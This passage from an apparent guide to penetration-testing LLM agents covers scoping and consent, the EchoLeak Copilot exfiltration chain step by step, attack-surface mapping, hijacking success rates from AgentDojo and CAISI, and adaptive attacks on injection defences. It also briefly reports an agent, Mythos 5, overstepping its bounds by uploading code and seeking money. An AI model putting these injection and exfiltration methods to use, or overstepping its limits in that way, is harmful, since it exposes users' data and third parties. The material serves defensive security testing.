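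The scope problem carries over because the agent chooses its own next step. Suppose the tester's hostile email asks the agent to send the last fifty orders to "the auditor". The agent might find the shop's real auditor in an old message and email him. The tester would have attacked only the listed mailbox, but someone outside the test would still have received an email. Each written limit therefore needs a technical control that enforces it whatever the model outputs.

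On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for training and evaluating what they call "super intelligence" (SI) agents. According to the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, operators should give the agent the least access it needs, use each set of machines only once, and route network traffic through a monitored gateway that permits only listed destinations. Operators should also expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents, but they can also apply to deployers.

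The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds some details that suit a penetration test. Operators should have a shutdown policy for when monitoring fails or someone tampers with it. Before restarting an agent, they should check that the logs, the list of permitted destinations and the shutdown mechanism work. They can also plant canaries, decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches something outside its bounds. In the shop's test, a canary could be an extra invented customer who isn't involved in any legitimate request.

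The US document's definition of an "SI control incident" could mislead a penetration tester. It covers significant *uninstructed* actions that break the operator's limits, and the agencies count actions caused by prompt injection as instructed. If a tester's email hijacks the support agent and the agent writes to a real customer, the event falls outside the definition. The shop's rules of engagement need a broader definition, such as any contact with a person or system that is not on the list, whatever caused it.

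Outsiders also need a way to recognise the test. The authorisation form of NCC Group, a security-testing firm, lists the addresses from which its testers will work, and activity from any other address during the test dates is not authorised. When the test involves an agent, these addresses no longer distinguish it from a real attack, because the activity triggered by the tester's email comes from the shop's own server. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports interim advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that if an agent communicates with third parties' systems, its owner should make the source of the activity as easy as possible to identify. The shop could add a technical header with a test number and a telephone number to every message from the test agent.

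### The Australian guidance beside the classic list

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government agency that advises on cyber security, issued a statement on the Hugging Face incident on 24 July. On 12 November it published *Securing AI testing environments*, which covers tests of models' cyber abilities and tests of agents that an organisation wants to use in cyber defence. It concentrates on higher-risk tests, where the agent has credentials, tools or network access, or the testers have reduced the model's safeguards.

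Most of its advice has a counterpart in the older pre-engagement list.

| Classic requirement | Australian guidance | Meaning for an agent test |
|---|---|---|
| Management approves the test in writing | Senior leaders authorise the testing and manage its risks | The person who signs knows what the agent can reach, as well as what the testers will send |
| Testers list the targets and confirm who owns them | Threat modelling covers how an agent could misuse tools, permissions or network access | The list includes every tool and outgoing connection |
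| The contract sets methods, start and end | Operators limit permissions and issue short-lived credentials that they can revoke | Access ends on the last day even if everyone forgets to remove it |
| Both sides agree on emergency contacts and conditions for stopping | Operators plan for incidents and test the emergency shutdown | Staff practise stopping the agent before the first attack |
| Testers report to the owner during the work | Staff monitor and oversee the agent | Somebody watches while the agent runs |
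| Testers follow written rules | Organisations do not rely solely on prompts or built-in safeguards | The environment blocks what the rules forbid |
| Testers check repairs within an agreed period | Organisations fix vulnerabilities and apply lessons from incidents to later tests | The test set-up gets repairs too |

The two lists differ most on how to stop a test. A phone call is enough to stop a human tester, but an agent may send another twenty emails before anyone answers the call. An untested shutdown is also a poor safeguard, because it may close the chat window but leave queued tool calls running.

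Threat modelling in PTES covers possible attackers, while in the Australian guidance it covers the agent itself and the damage it could do with its own tools. The furniture shop needs both, because an outsider with a motive to attack it could use the agent's access to do so.

The guidance's four key actions do not include getting permission from third parties, so PTES remains the better starting point for that. The guidance also excludes the security of production environments, for which the agency refers readers to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* as a complementary document. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* describes that document as guidance from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. The agency's advice in the article includes human approval for high-impact actions and checks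 on third-party tools before deployment. A tester who attacks the shop's live agent would have to use both the guidance and the advice for production environments.

### Who has to consent

The furniture shop wrote the program that runs its agent, but it rents the model from a provider, the server from a cloud host and the mailbox from an email company. The shop's signed authorisation covers an attack only on its own program, settings and data. Each of the other companies has to agree separately or have a published policy that already allows the test.

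Under NCC Group's form, the client must obtain these permissions. According to the form, Microsoft no longer requires advance approval for tests of resources on Azure, its cloud platform, but this waiver does not apply to any other Microsoft cloud service. If the shop ran its agent on Azure and kept its mailbox in Microsoft 365, the waiver would cover the server but not the mailbox. Such policies change, so the shop should read the current version and keep a copy with the contract.

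PTES predates rented language models and has no obvious place for the model provider. The closest match is the internet provider, which PTES warns may block traffic it considers malicious, a risk the customer must knowingly accept. A model provider that watches for misuse could likewise mistake several hundred injection attempts for a real attack and suspend the shop's account, which would also take down the live agent if it shares the account. The shop should ask for written confirmation that it may test its own application with hostile prompts, though this permission would not extend to the provider's servers. The testers also need a security contact at the provider, because an injection that works on the shop's agent may work on other customers' agents too.

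If the email company refuses, the tester can replace the mailbox with an imitation that the shop controls. The tester then needs no outside permission, but the test will miss any weakness in the real mailbox's filters and settings, and the tester should note this in the report.

Consent is harder to get from customers because the shop can't sensibly ask thousands of people whether a stranger may try to steal their addresses, so it is best to keep them out of the test. It is also best to keep out companies that nobody expects the agent to contact. They cannot consent in advance to an accident, so only technical limits protect them.

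Anthropic's case also shows why the testing contract should assign each precaution to one party. Two competent companies had different understandings of whether the machines were online. The contract for the support agent could name the person who tests the network connection and require a signed result before work starts. It should also state who informs whom after an incident. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a May 2026 NIST workshop with more than 400 participants identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities.

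### A scope for the support agent

If the shop orders a two-week test on a copy of its agent, the scope could fit on one page, with a technical limit listed next to each written one.

| Item | Written limit | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Testers use three customer accounts and one employee account made for the test | The accounts and the agent's credentials expire on the last evening |
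| Tools | The agent may read messages, query the database, send messages and save notes | The program rejects every other function call |
| Test data | The database contains 2,000 invented customers and their orders | The copy has no connection to the live database |
| Model provider | The provider confirms the dates, the account and the kinds of attack in writing | The test uses its own account, so a suspension leaves the live agent running |
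| Outbound connections | The agent may reach the model, the test database and the test mail server | A gateway blocks and logs everything else |
| Spending | Model fees may not exceed £200 | The gateway counts the cost and cuts off the model at the limit |
| Stop switch | The lead tester and a named employee may each stop the test without asking anyone | One command revokes the agent's access to the model, mail and database |

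The connections need the most care. A mail server is a single permitted address, but it can deliver to anyone. PyPI was also a single address, and fifteen systems elsewhere ran what Mythos 5 had uploaded there. The shop's test mail server must check the recipient of every message and refuse any outside the test. The tester can register ordinary-looking domains for the invented customers' email addresses, which keeps the data realistic without the risk of emailing a stranger. The employee's browser should also be behind the gateway, because an image link in the agent's answer can leak data when the browser loads it.

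The £200 spending limit is based on the test plan. Two routes, with ten wordings each and thirty attempts per wording, make 600 runs. If each run costs 20p in model fees, the total is £120, which leaves some room for repeats. The limit would also stop a runaway loop before it became expensive. The agent itself should have no means of payment. Mythos 5 tried several ways to get money for a phone number it needed to open an account, and it failed by luck, not because the test design prevented it.

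Participants in the NIST workshop discussed why a simple off switch may not be enough. An agent can use several connected services, so isolating one machine may not stop it. In the shop's case, the mail server may still hold queued messages after the agent's server has gone down. The stop command therefore has to revoke each credential and freeze the mail queue. The team should test it on the first morning, while the agent is busy, and check the mail server and database logs to confirm that all activity has ended.

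The rules of engagement also require the testers to stop if the gateway blocks an attempt to reach an unlisted destination, a real customer's name appears in the data, the monitoring fails, or the logs show activity that the testers didn't cause. A blocked connection may be harmless, such as a program looking for an update, and the testers can find that out in a few minutes and restart. If they had planned to reach that destination, they need a signed change to the scope before restarting.

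A test on the copy doesn't show whether the live agent has the same weakness. To check, the shop could authorise one short session on the live agent. The tester would reuse the wording that worked best, but change it to request only that an invented customer's record be sent to the tester's own mailbox. An employee would hold every outgoing message until she had read it.

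## Mapping the attack surface: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Port scans and version checks reveal little about an LLM agent, because an attacker gets in through text that the agent reads. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an outsider steal a company's internal data by sending one email. Once the owner has signed the scope, the tester therefore has to find out where the text an agent reads comes from.

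### Who found the flaw and how serious it was

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. In January 2025, Aim Labs, Aim Security's research department, reported to Microsoft that an outsider could make the assistant leak this material. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed the case from public sources in *EchoLeak*. They date Microsoft's full fix to May and the public disclosure to 11 June.

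The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software vulnerabilities. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the register's entry, includes two severity scores: 9.3 out of 10 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from NIST's National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft assumed that the attack crosses from one protected system into another and can change some data, while NIST assumed neither.

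Microsoft said in its notice, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers didn't need to do anything. Three days after the disclosure, CISA also recorded no exploitation. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a later paper on chained attacks, likewise reports no known exploitation against customers. Customers could hardly have checked this themselves, because the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

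The register's entry for EchoLeak lists no version number because Copilot is a hosted service, which Microsoft patches for everyone at once. A scanner that checks version numbers against the register could not have flagged the flaw, even after disclosure. Vulnerability analysis of a hosted agent therefore has to start from how the system is built.

In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the head of the laboratory, Ravia (2025), calls the flaw the first of its kind in a major AI application. "Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to click anything, although an employee still has to ask Copilot a question. Aim Security also sold a defence against such attacks, so it had a reason to stress the flaw's novelty. In a blog post of the same title, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen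 products. One of those attacks was in Copilot. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), researchers found in February 2024 that a phishing email could make Copilot collect data from an inbox and hide it in a link, which the victim then had to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024.

After EchoLeak was repaired, Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), a notice dated 4 June 2026, reported another command-injection flaw that an attacker could use to get information out of Copilot.

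### From the inbox to the attacker's server

The attack began with an email from outside the company. Microsoft used a classifier to keep prompt injections from reaching the model, but it let the email through because the researchers worded their instructions as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioned an AI. Ravia considers such emails inherently hard to detect, because the same sentences could be a request to a colleague.

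The attack took effect only when the employee asked Copilot something and the retrieval step selected the email as relevant. Retrieval programs commonly cut documents into passages and fetch the ones closest in meaning to the question. The researchers therefore wrote one long email with passages on many common office subjects, so that many different questions would each match some part of it. They did this without knowing how Copilot's retrieval worked. An attacker could also study the company and guess what its employees will ask, but Ravia expected few matches from that.

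The model then had a stranger's email and the company's internal documents in the same context. The email contained instructions to pick out the most sensitive information there, and the model followed them. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. The attacker needed no password because Copilot already had the employee's access.

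Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot could not send email on its own. The researchers therefore had it write a web address with the stolen data inside. Microsoft filtered external links out of Copilot's answers, but the filter missed links written in an alternative notation. The researchers used that notation for an image, which a browser loads without a click.

The one remaining defence was that the browser would load images only from a list of approved sites. The list had more than two dozen entries, many of them Microsoft services. One of these, part of Teams, would fetch any address that a caller gave it. The browser therefore sent its request to the Teams service, which passed the data on to the attacker's server.

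| Step | Boundary that failed | Would a classic test have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted mail | The classifier between outside mail and the model | Neither a port scan nor a web-application test. The tester has to send instructions that read like business mail |
| Retrieval | The separation of strangers' mail from internal documents | Neither. The employee may read both, so a test of permissions finds nothing wrong |
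| Model context | The separation of text to read from instructions to follow | Neither. Ordinary web software doesn't take orders from a document |
| Output | The filter that removes external links | A web-application test, in part. The tester can try other notations, but must first get the model to write them |
| Outbound request | The list of approved image sites | A web-application test. The tester reads the list and checks whether an approved service fetches other addresses |

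Reddy and Gujral match the steps of the attack to OWASP's top-ten list for ordinary web applications. For example, they put the hidden instructions under injection and the retrieval of the email under broken access control. These labels fit once somebody has explained the attack. A web tester using that list would probably have found only the faults in the output filter and the list of allowed sites, and neither looks urgent until an outsider can make Copilot write a link. A prompt specialist could also have missed the attack by giving up when ordinary links disappeared from the answers.

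### Listing what the agent reads, does and stores

Intelligence gathering for an agent should produce four lists: what the agent reads, which tools it has, where data can leave and what the system stores. The tester can ask the agent for some of this, but the model may list a tool that doesn't exist or leave one out. The agent's code and settings are more reliable, if the owner will share them.

To list what the agent reads, the tester can take the full context of several ordinary tasks from the logs and trace each piece back to the people who can write it. OWASP's AI Exchange lists four kinds of outside input to look for: users' requests, retrieved documents, tool results and messages from other agents. Retrieval needs a separate test, in which the tester adds a document with a harmless, unusual phrase by a route an attacker could use, such as a wiki edit, and checks whether the phrase appears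 in the context. Testing whether the model obeys such a document makes sense only after this check. OWASP also recommends trying documents that match the question poorly, because ranking programs sometimes return unexpected passages.

Each tool needs an entry listing what it can do, whose account it uses and which limits the code enforces. The account matters because it can limit what an attacker reaches. Copilot worked with the rights of the employee who asked the question, so an attacker could get at most what that employee could see. The furniture shop's shared database account sets no such limit. OWASP advises testers to bypass the model and send tool calls directly to the layer that checks permissions. If the function returns another customer's record, the only safeguard is a sentence in the system prompt, which an injection can get past.

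In EchoLeak, the data left with an image request, so a list of exit routes for data that contained only the agent's tools would have missed it. The tester should therefore include everything that displays the agent's output or fetches an address from it, such as browsers and link previews. Some of these requests never pass through the company's network. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research assistant in which a hidden instruction in an email made the assistant visit the attacker's address from the provider's side. The company's own monitoring might not detect such a request. Testers can watch for these requests on their own server if it is on the list of permitted destinations.

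Stored text includes the agent's memory, search index, logs, system prompt and tool descriptions. Developers sometimes treat the system prompt and tool descriptions as secret. According to an SC Media article produced with OWASP, the 2026 list of LLM risks advises developers to assume that attackers can discover both, and to keep passwords and access tokens out of them. The search index can also leak. It usually stores each passage as a list of numbers, and OWASP asks testers with access to the index to try to reconstruct the original text from them. The tester should also delete a document and check that it disappears from the index, since a stale copy may keep a withdrawn price list or a former customer's address in use.

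### Deciding who would attack, and by which path

In Reddy and Gujral's threat model for EchoLeak, the attacker wants internal data and can email an employee but cannot use Copilot directly. The victim works normally and occasionally asks Copilot questions. The company has its usual spam filter, and Microsoft has its classifier, link filter and list of approved sites.

PTES would have the tester describe the attacker's goal and means in much the same way, but the employee's habits are an unusual addition. A flawed server can be attacked at any hour, whereas EchoLeak worked only when somebody asked a question that made Copilot retrieve the email. At the furniture shop, the tester should find out when employees ask the agent to clear the queue and whether they read its replies before those are sent. A hostile email that arrives on Friday evening may sit unread until Monday, then enter the agent's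 context with two hundred others.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick first check. An agent is at risk of data theft if it has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can write, and has a way to send data out. The support agent has all three. The check doesn't cover other kinds of harm. A customer could persuade the agent to promise a refund even if it had no access to private data, and someone could run up the model fees by sending it ten thousand long messages even if it had no way to send data out.

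The tester should consider different kinds of attackers. An estranged husband might want one customer's new address, and he would probably send a single polite email, which an alarm for bulk queries would not catch. A competitor might want the whole order book. A dismissed employee may know the wording of the system prompt.

Vulnerability analysis then turns each threat into a testable path. One path for the support agent runs from the delivery instructions into the context, through the database query and out in an email. Like a match in a scanner's report, this path still needs proof. OWASP advises testers to check first that each control works in normal use, because otherwise they cannot tell whether an attack defeated a filter or the filter was never switched on.

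### Classic tests for the software around the model

Most of an agent is ordinary software, and the older techniques still apply to it. A port scan may find a search index left open to the internet, though it will not find a prompt injection. Version checks are still useful for the mail server, the database and the code libraries.

OWASP gives the example of an MCP server, which offers tools to agents through a shared protocol. The server may be vulnerable to SQL injection, cross-site scripting (an attacker's code runs in another user's browser) or server-side request forgery (an attacker makes a server fetch an address the attacker chooses). Reddy and Gujral put the Teams service in EchoLeak in this last category. The programs that extract text from PDF and Office files also need testing, because a malformed file can exploit them before any text reaches the model.

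Access-control tests also remain useful, but the tester should run them directly on the retrieval system, because testing only the agent would miss cases where the index returns a forbidden passage and the model declines to repeat it. OWASP suggests querying the index with different users' credentials and comparing the results with what each user may read in the original files. The index fails if it returns any passage that the user may not read.

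In the furniture shop, a web tester would examine the order form and the staff chat window as on any other site, paying extra attention to the chat window because it displays text that a stranger may have influenced. The tester would also read the list of sites from which the browser may load images and check whether each one would forward a request. This check may take an afternoon, and it covers the part of the EchoLeak chain that a conventional tester is best placed to find.

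### What the threat catalogues add

A tester who lists attack paths from experience will forget some. MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's two top-ten lists, for LLM applications and for agents, help fill the gaps. ATLAS covers attackers' techniques, as MITRE's older ATT&CK does for conventional networks, while the OWASP lists cover weaknesses. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to 25 frameworks, including ATLAS, so a tester can start from a weakness on the map and find the related material in ATLAS.

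OWASP (2026) published the current *Top 10 for LLM Applications* on 3 August. The top three risks are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (giving a system more power to act than it needs). Risks from the supply chain come fourth, and poisoned data or models fifth. Unbounded consumption is sixth and misinformation seventh, followed by the exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings and, in tenth place, improper output handling.

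Earlier editions of the OWASP LLM Top 10 relied on practitioners' votes. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* reports that votes made up 75% of the weight in 2026 and incident data the other 25%. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then used classifiers it had built to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. The organisers kept the data's share small so that one unusual year could not overturn the vote, but it was enough to move some entries. Voters had put misinformation near the bottom, but it rose from ninth to seventh because it was near the top in the incident records.

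Prompt injection came first because of the votes. It would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to block injections, so fewer successful ones reach the public databases. That is plausible, but the figures would look the same if attackers seldom used the method. Classification may also affect the count. Microsoft describes EchoLeak as an information disclosure flaw in its title, but the entry's weakness code is for injection, so it could reasonably have been filed under either heading.

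The ranking is a poor guide to the order of a test. Improper output handling fell from fifth place to last in 2026, but according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the entry now explicitly covers programs that automatically fetch URLs in a model's output, which is how the data got out in EchoLeak. A tester who worked down the list and ran out of time would miss this entry. Rankings also change between editions. Output handling was number two in the 2023 edition that Reddy and Gujral used, so a report should give an entry's name and year as well as its number.

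The organisers of the 2026 list advise developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that little breaks when someone fools the model. For models with tools and memory, they refer readers to the agentic list, which OWASP (2025) released in December 2025. OWASP gave EchoLeak as an example of the first entry, agent goal hijack. The other nine, as Giskard (2025) lists them, are tool misuse and exploitation, identity and privilege abuse, supply chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents.

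The furniture shop's tester needs both lists. Using the LLM list, the tester checks the search index and how the chat window displays answers. The agentic list adds the shared database account and the saved notes. Insecure communication between agents does not apply because the shop has only one agent. The tester should record that reason, since OWASP treats an untested category as a finding and the shop may add a second agent next year.

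### The support agent's attack surface

The tester can use the four lists and the catalogues to map the support agent. The third column gives the limits the tester finds before any attack.

| Point | Who can influence it or receive data from it | Present limit | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in: shared mailbox | Anyone who knows the address | A filter scans incoming mail | Send a harmless instruction worded as a customer's request |
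| Way in: delivery instructions | Anyone who places an order | None | Put the same instruction in the order form |
| Way in: staff chat window | Employees, and anyone whose text they paste into it | Staff log in with a password | Paste a test customer's message and see whether the agent treats it as an order |
| Way in: policy documents | Employees who can edit the shared folder | Folder permissions | Add a marked document and see which questions bring it up |
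| Way in and store: memory notes | The agent, and through it anyone whose text it reads | None | Read the existing notes and trace where each came from |
| Tool: read a message | The agent's mail account | The account should open only the shared mailbox | Call the function directly for a manager's mailbox |
| Tool: query the database | One account that can read every customer's record | A rule in the system prompt | Call the function directly for an unrelated customer |
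| Tool and exit: send a message | Any email address | A rule in the system prompt | Call the function directly with an unrelated test address |
| Exit: the employee's browser | The owner of any site from which it loads an image | A list of approved sites | Have the agent display an image from the tester's server |
| Store: system prompt and tool descriptions | Anyone who gets the agent to repeat them | A rule in the system prompt | Search the text for passwords and keys |
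| Store: logs and search index | Employees with access, and a thief with a backup | Server permissions | Look for customers' details and for documents that staff have deleted |

Text can enter at five points on this map and data can leave at two, so there are ten paths from entry to exit. The tester would start with the mailbox and the delivery instructions, because a stranger can use both without help. The policy documents would come later, unless suppliers can also access the shared folder.

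The shop can also use the map to judge a proposed repair before building it. For example, letting the agent write only to the address a message came from would not stop the theft, because the attacker sent the message and would receive the stolen orders in an ordinary reply.

It would be better to limit the database query. The program could look up which customer owns the sender's address and have the function return only that customer's records, whatever input the model gives it. A hijacked agent could then give the attacker little more than his own orders. The tester would need to add a row for the sender's address, since the limit now depends on it. If the mail server accepts forged senders, an attacker could pose as another customer, set a different reply address and receive that customer's data.

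## Exploits that work only some of the time: the US agent-hijacking tests

One successful attack proves that an outsider can hijack an LLM agent, just as it would prove a flaw in a server, but it doesn't show how many attempts an attacker would need. One failed attempt doesn't rule out an attack either. Agent testers therefore report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal under a stated counting rule.

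In January 2025 NIST's US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published experiments showing how much this rate depends on who writes the attack and how many times they try it.

### AgentDojo

The centre used a test environment from ETH Zurich, described in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It simulates an office workspace (with mail, calendar and files), a Slack team chat, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has its own data and tools, and some of the data has places where an attacker could plausibly insert text, such as the body of an email.

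A "user task" is an honest request, such as counting the appointments on a certain day. An "injection task" is what the attacker wants, such as having a security code sent to a stranger. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The workspace setting has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which makes 240 cases. The first version of AgentDojo had 629 cases across its four settings. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the total at over 900.

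After each run, a program checks whether the agent sent the email or moved the money. Debenedetti and colleagues used a program rather than a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. Their targeted attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's task.

Under this rule, an agent that obeys the attacker but fails to complete the task counts as safe. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and they suggest that weaker models often failed to finish the attacker's task even after the injection had worked. AgentDojo therefore also gives the agent each injection task as an ordinary request to check whether it can complete it. The furniture shop's tester can do the same by acting as an employee and asking the support agent to email fifty invented orders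 to a test address. If the agent can't do that, failed attacks are not evidence that it resists injection.

### From 11% to 81%

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports tests on agents that ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024. The model had been one of the most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack hijacked it 11% of the time.

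The centre's staff and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the workspace's user tasks and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the team had written them for the workspace.

Setting tasks aside for measurement kept attacks tuned to specific tasks from inflating the score. A tester who rewords an email until it works on one order may have found wording that works only on that order. The shop's tester should likewise write the attacks with one set of invented orders and measure them with another.

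CAISI also spent several days repairing bugs in AgentDojo and adding injection tasks. In the new tasks, the attacker tries to make the agent run a program from an untrusted address, send all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, or write personal phishing emails to everyone the user is due to meet. The agent often complied with each type of attack. CAISI released its version of the code so other testers can build on it. The US government's data catalogue lists it as NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*.

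CAISI looked more closely at five injection tasks. The mildest has the agent send a harmless email to a stranger, and the worst has it email away the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand. The average success rate was 57%, but some tasks succeeded far more often than others. Running a malicious script, which can enable further attacks on the user's computer, had a high success rate. Stealing data succeeded less often but could do great harm. Because the average doesn't show these differences in frequency and harm, the shop's tester should record separate rates for leaking one order and for leaking the whole customer table.

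### Twenty-five tries

AgentDojo normally runs each attack once. CAISI repeated the attacks on the five tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. For the 80% figure, an attack evidently counts as successful if at least one of the 25 tries worked.

If each try has the same chance of success, *p*, and no try affects another, the chance that *n* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

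1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If every case had the same 57% chance of success on each try, the chance of all 25 tries failing would be 0.43^25, or less than one in a billion. CAISI would then have seen a success rate of nearly 100% after 25 tries.

The observed 80% suggests that the chance of success per try differed a great deal between cases. If four-fifths of the cases each had a 71% chance per try and the rest had none, the average would be 57% for one try and 80% after 25, which matches both figures. The real distribution was less simple, because the rates for individual tasks also changed considerably with repetition. But an attack with only a 3% chance per try has a 53% chance of working at least once in 25, so most of the cases where the attack never worked probably had a chance of a few per cent at most.

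Repetition helps an attacker most when the chance of success per try is neither very high nor close to zero, so the formula overestimates the effect of repetition when applied to an average over cases with different success rates. A tester who has failed 25 times with one wording will usually learn more from a new wording than from another 25 tries.

Results for a later model show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula, applied to the 4.7% rate, predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, and 99% for a hundred, which is far too high.

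The formula also assumes that the tester restores the agent's memory between runs, so that one try does not affect the next.

### How many runs a test needs

Suppose an attack works 1% of the time and the tester wants a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. The number of runs must satisfy

1 − 0.99^*n* ≥ 0.95, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The tester needs 299 runs. For small rates, dividing 3 by the rate gives nearly the same answer.

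An exploit that works 1% of the time is worth finding if the attacker can easily retry it. An attacker who sends the shop a hundred such emails has a 63% chance that at least one works, assuming the attempts are independent and nobody notices the earlier ones.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on an exploit's success rate after *n* attempts that all fail. At 95% confidence, the highest rate still compatible with those failures is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* once *n* is above about 30.

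| Runs, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

A tester who tries an attack once, fails and crosses it off the list has ruled out almost nothing.

The scope for the support agent allowed thirty attempts for each of ten wordings on each of two routes. A wording that fails all thirty times could still work almost one time in ten. If all 300 attempts on a route fail, the tester could pool them and report an upper limit of 1%, but that limit covers only the average of the ten wordings. One wording could work 9.5% of the time and the others never, and the average would still be just under 1%.

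It is better to use the thirty attempts to look for promising wordings and then measure the best one properly. The planned runs leave £80 of the spending limit, and 299 more runs with one wording would cost about £60. The measurement has to use only these new runs because the highest-scoring of the ten wordings probably had some luck, so its first thirty results overstate its reliability.

Small samples also give imprecise rates when some attempts succeed. Three successes in thirty give a rate of 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. If a repair has only reduced the rate to 5%, all thirty attack attempts in a retest will fail about one time in five, and the team will wrongly think it has fixed the fault.

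### Zero successes in 720 runs

These limits apply only to the attacks that the tester tried. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a mode that replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. A firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded.

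If the 720 runs were independent and alike, the true success rate for these attacks would be at most about 0.4%. The CAISI results suggest the runs were probably not alike. If each scenario either always works or never does, nine of its ten runs add no information, so the firm has 72 results instead of 720, and up to 4% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger then wrote his own attack, which succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts. According to Heaton, Rehberger built a website that looked like an archive of notebook records and asked the agent only to summarise a page. The server refused the agent's normal request, so the agent tried a command-line tool and received a ZIP file. It unpacked the file, declined to run the unknown program inside and wrote its own small script. But it ran the script in the unpacked folder,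 where Rehberger had put a file with the same name as a standard system component, so the script loaded his file instead.

Neither upper limit covered this attack, because the 72 scenarios seem to have included nothing like it. A filter for hostile instructions would also have had little to detect, since the page never told the agent to do anything harmful.

### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested how much a fixed set of attacks can miss. They took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them. When the researchers attacked each defence with methods adapted to it, the success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12.

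The automated attacks work in a loop. The attacking program proposes several texts, sends them to the defended system and scores how close each came to the goal. It keeps the best ones, alters them and tries again. In one version, a second language model writes the new texts, and in another, the attacking model is also trained on its scores with reinforcement learning.

One defence, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. Another, Spotlighting, uses special markers to show the model which text to trust. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these defences, but the adaptive search raised the rate above 95% for both. A third defence, MetaSecAlign, is a model trained to resist injection, and the attack success rate against it rose from 2% to 96%. The adaptive search was also tested against four separate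 filters that scan for injections, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth.

Many of the successful texts did not look like attacks. One read as ordinary business mail, like the EchoLeak email, and claimed that company policy required staff to log every calendar change by deleting a certain file.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo tasks. At least one participant succeeded on each challenge, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a selection of them.

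These rates come from a strong attacker. The search against the filters had access to each filter's confidence score, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not limit its computing power. A stranger who writes to the furniture shop sees at most a reply. His first email is unlikely to have a 95% chance of success, so the shop should not treat that figure as a forecast.

But the stranger can practise elsewhere by renting the same model, building a rough copy of the support agent and refining his email on it, much as a network tester rebuilds a target in a laboratory. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes a case where this worked. GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trains to find injections. After practising in a simulation, it attacked an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of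 one item to $0.50, listed an expensive new item at the same price and cancelled another customer's order.

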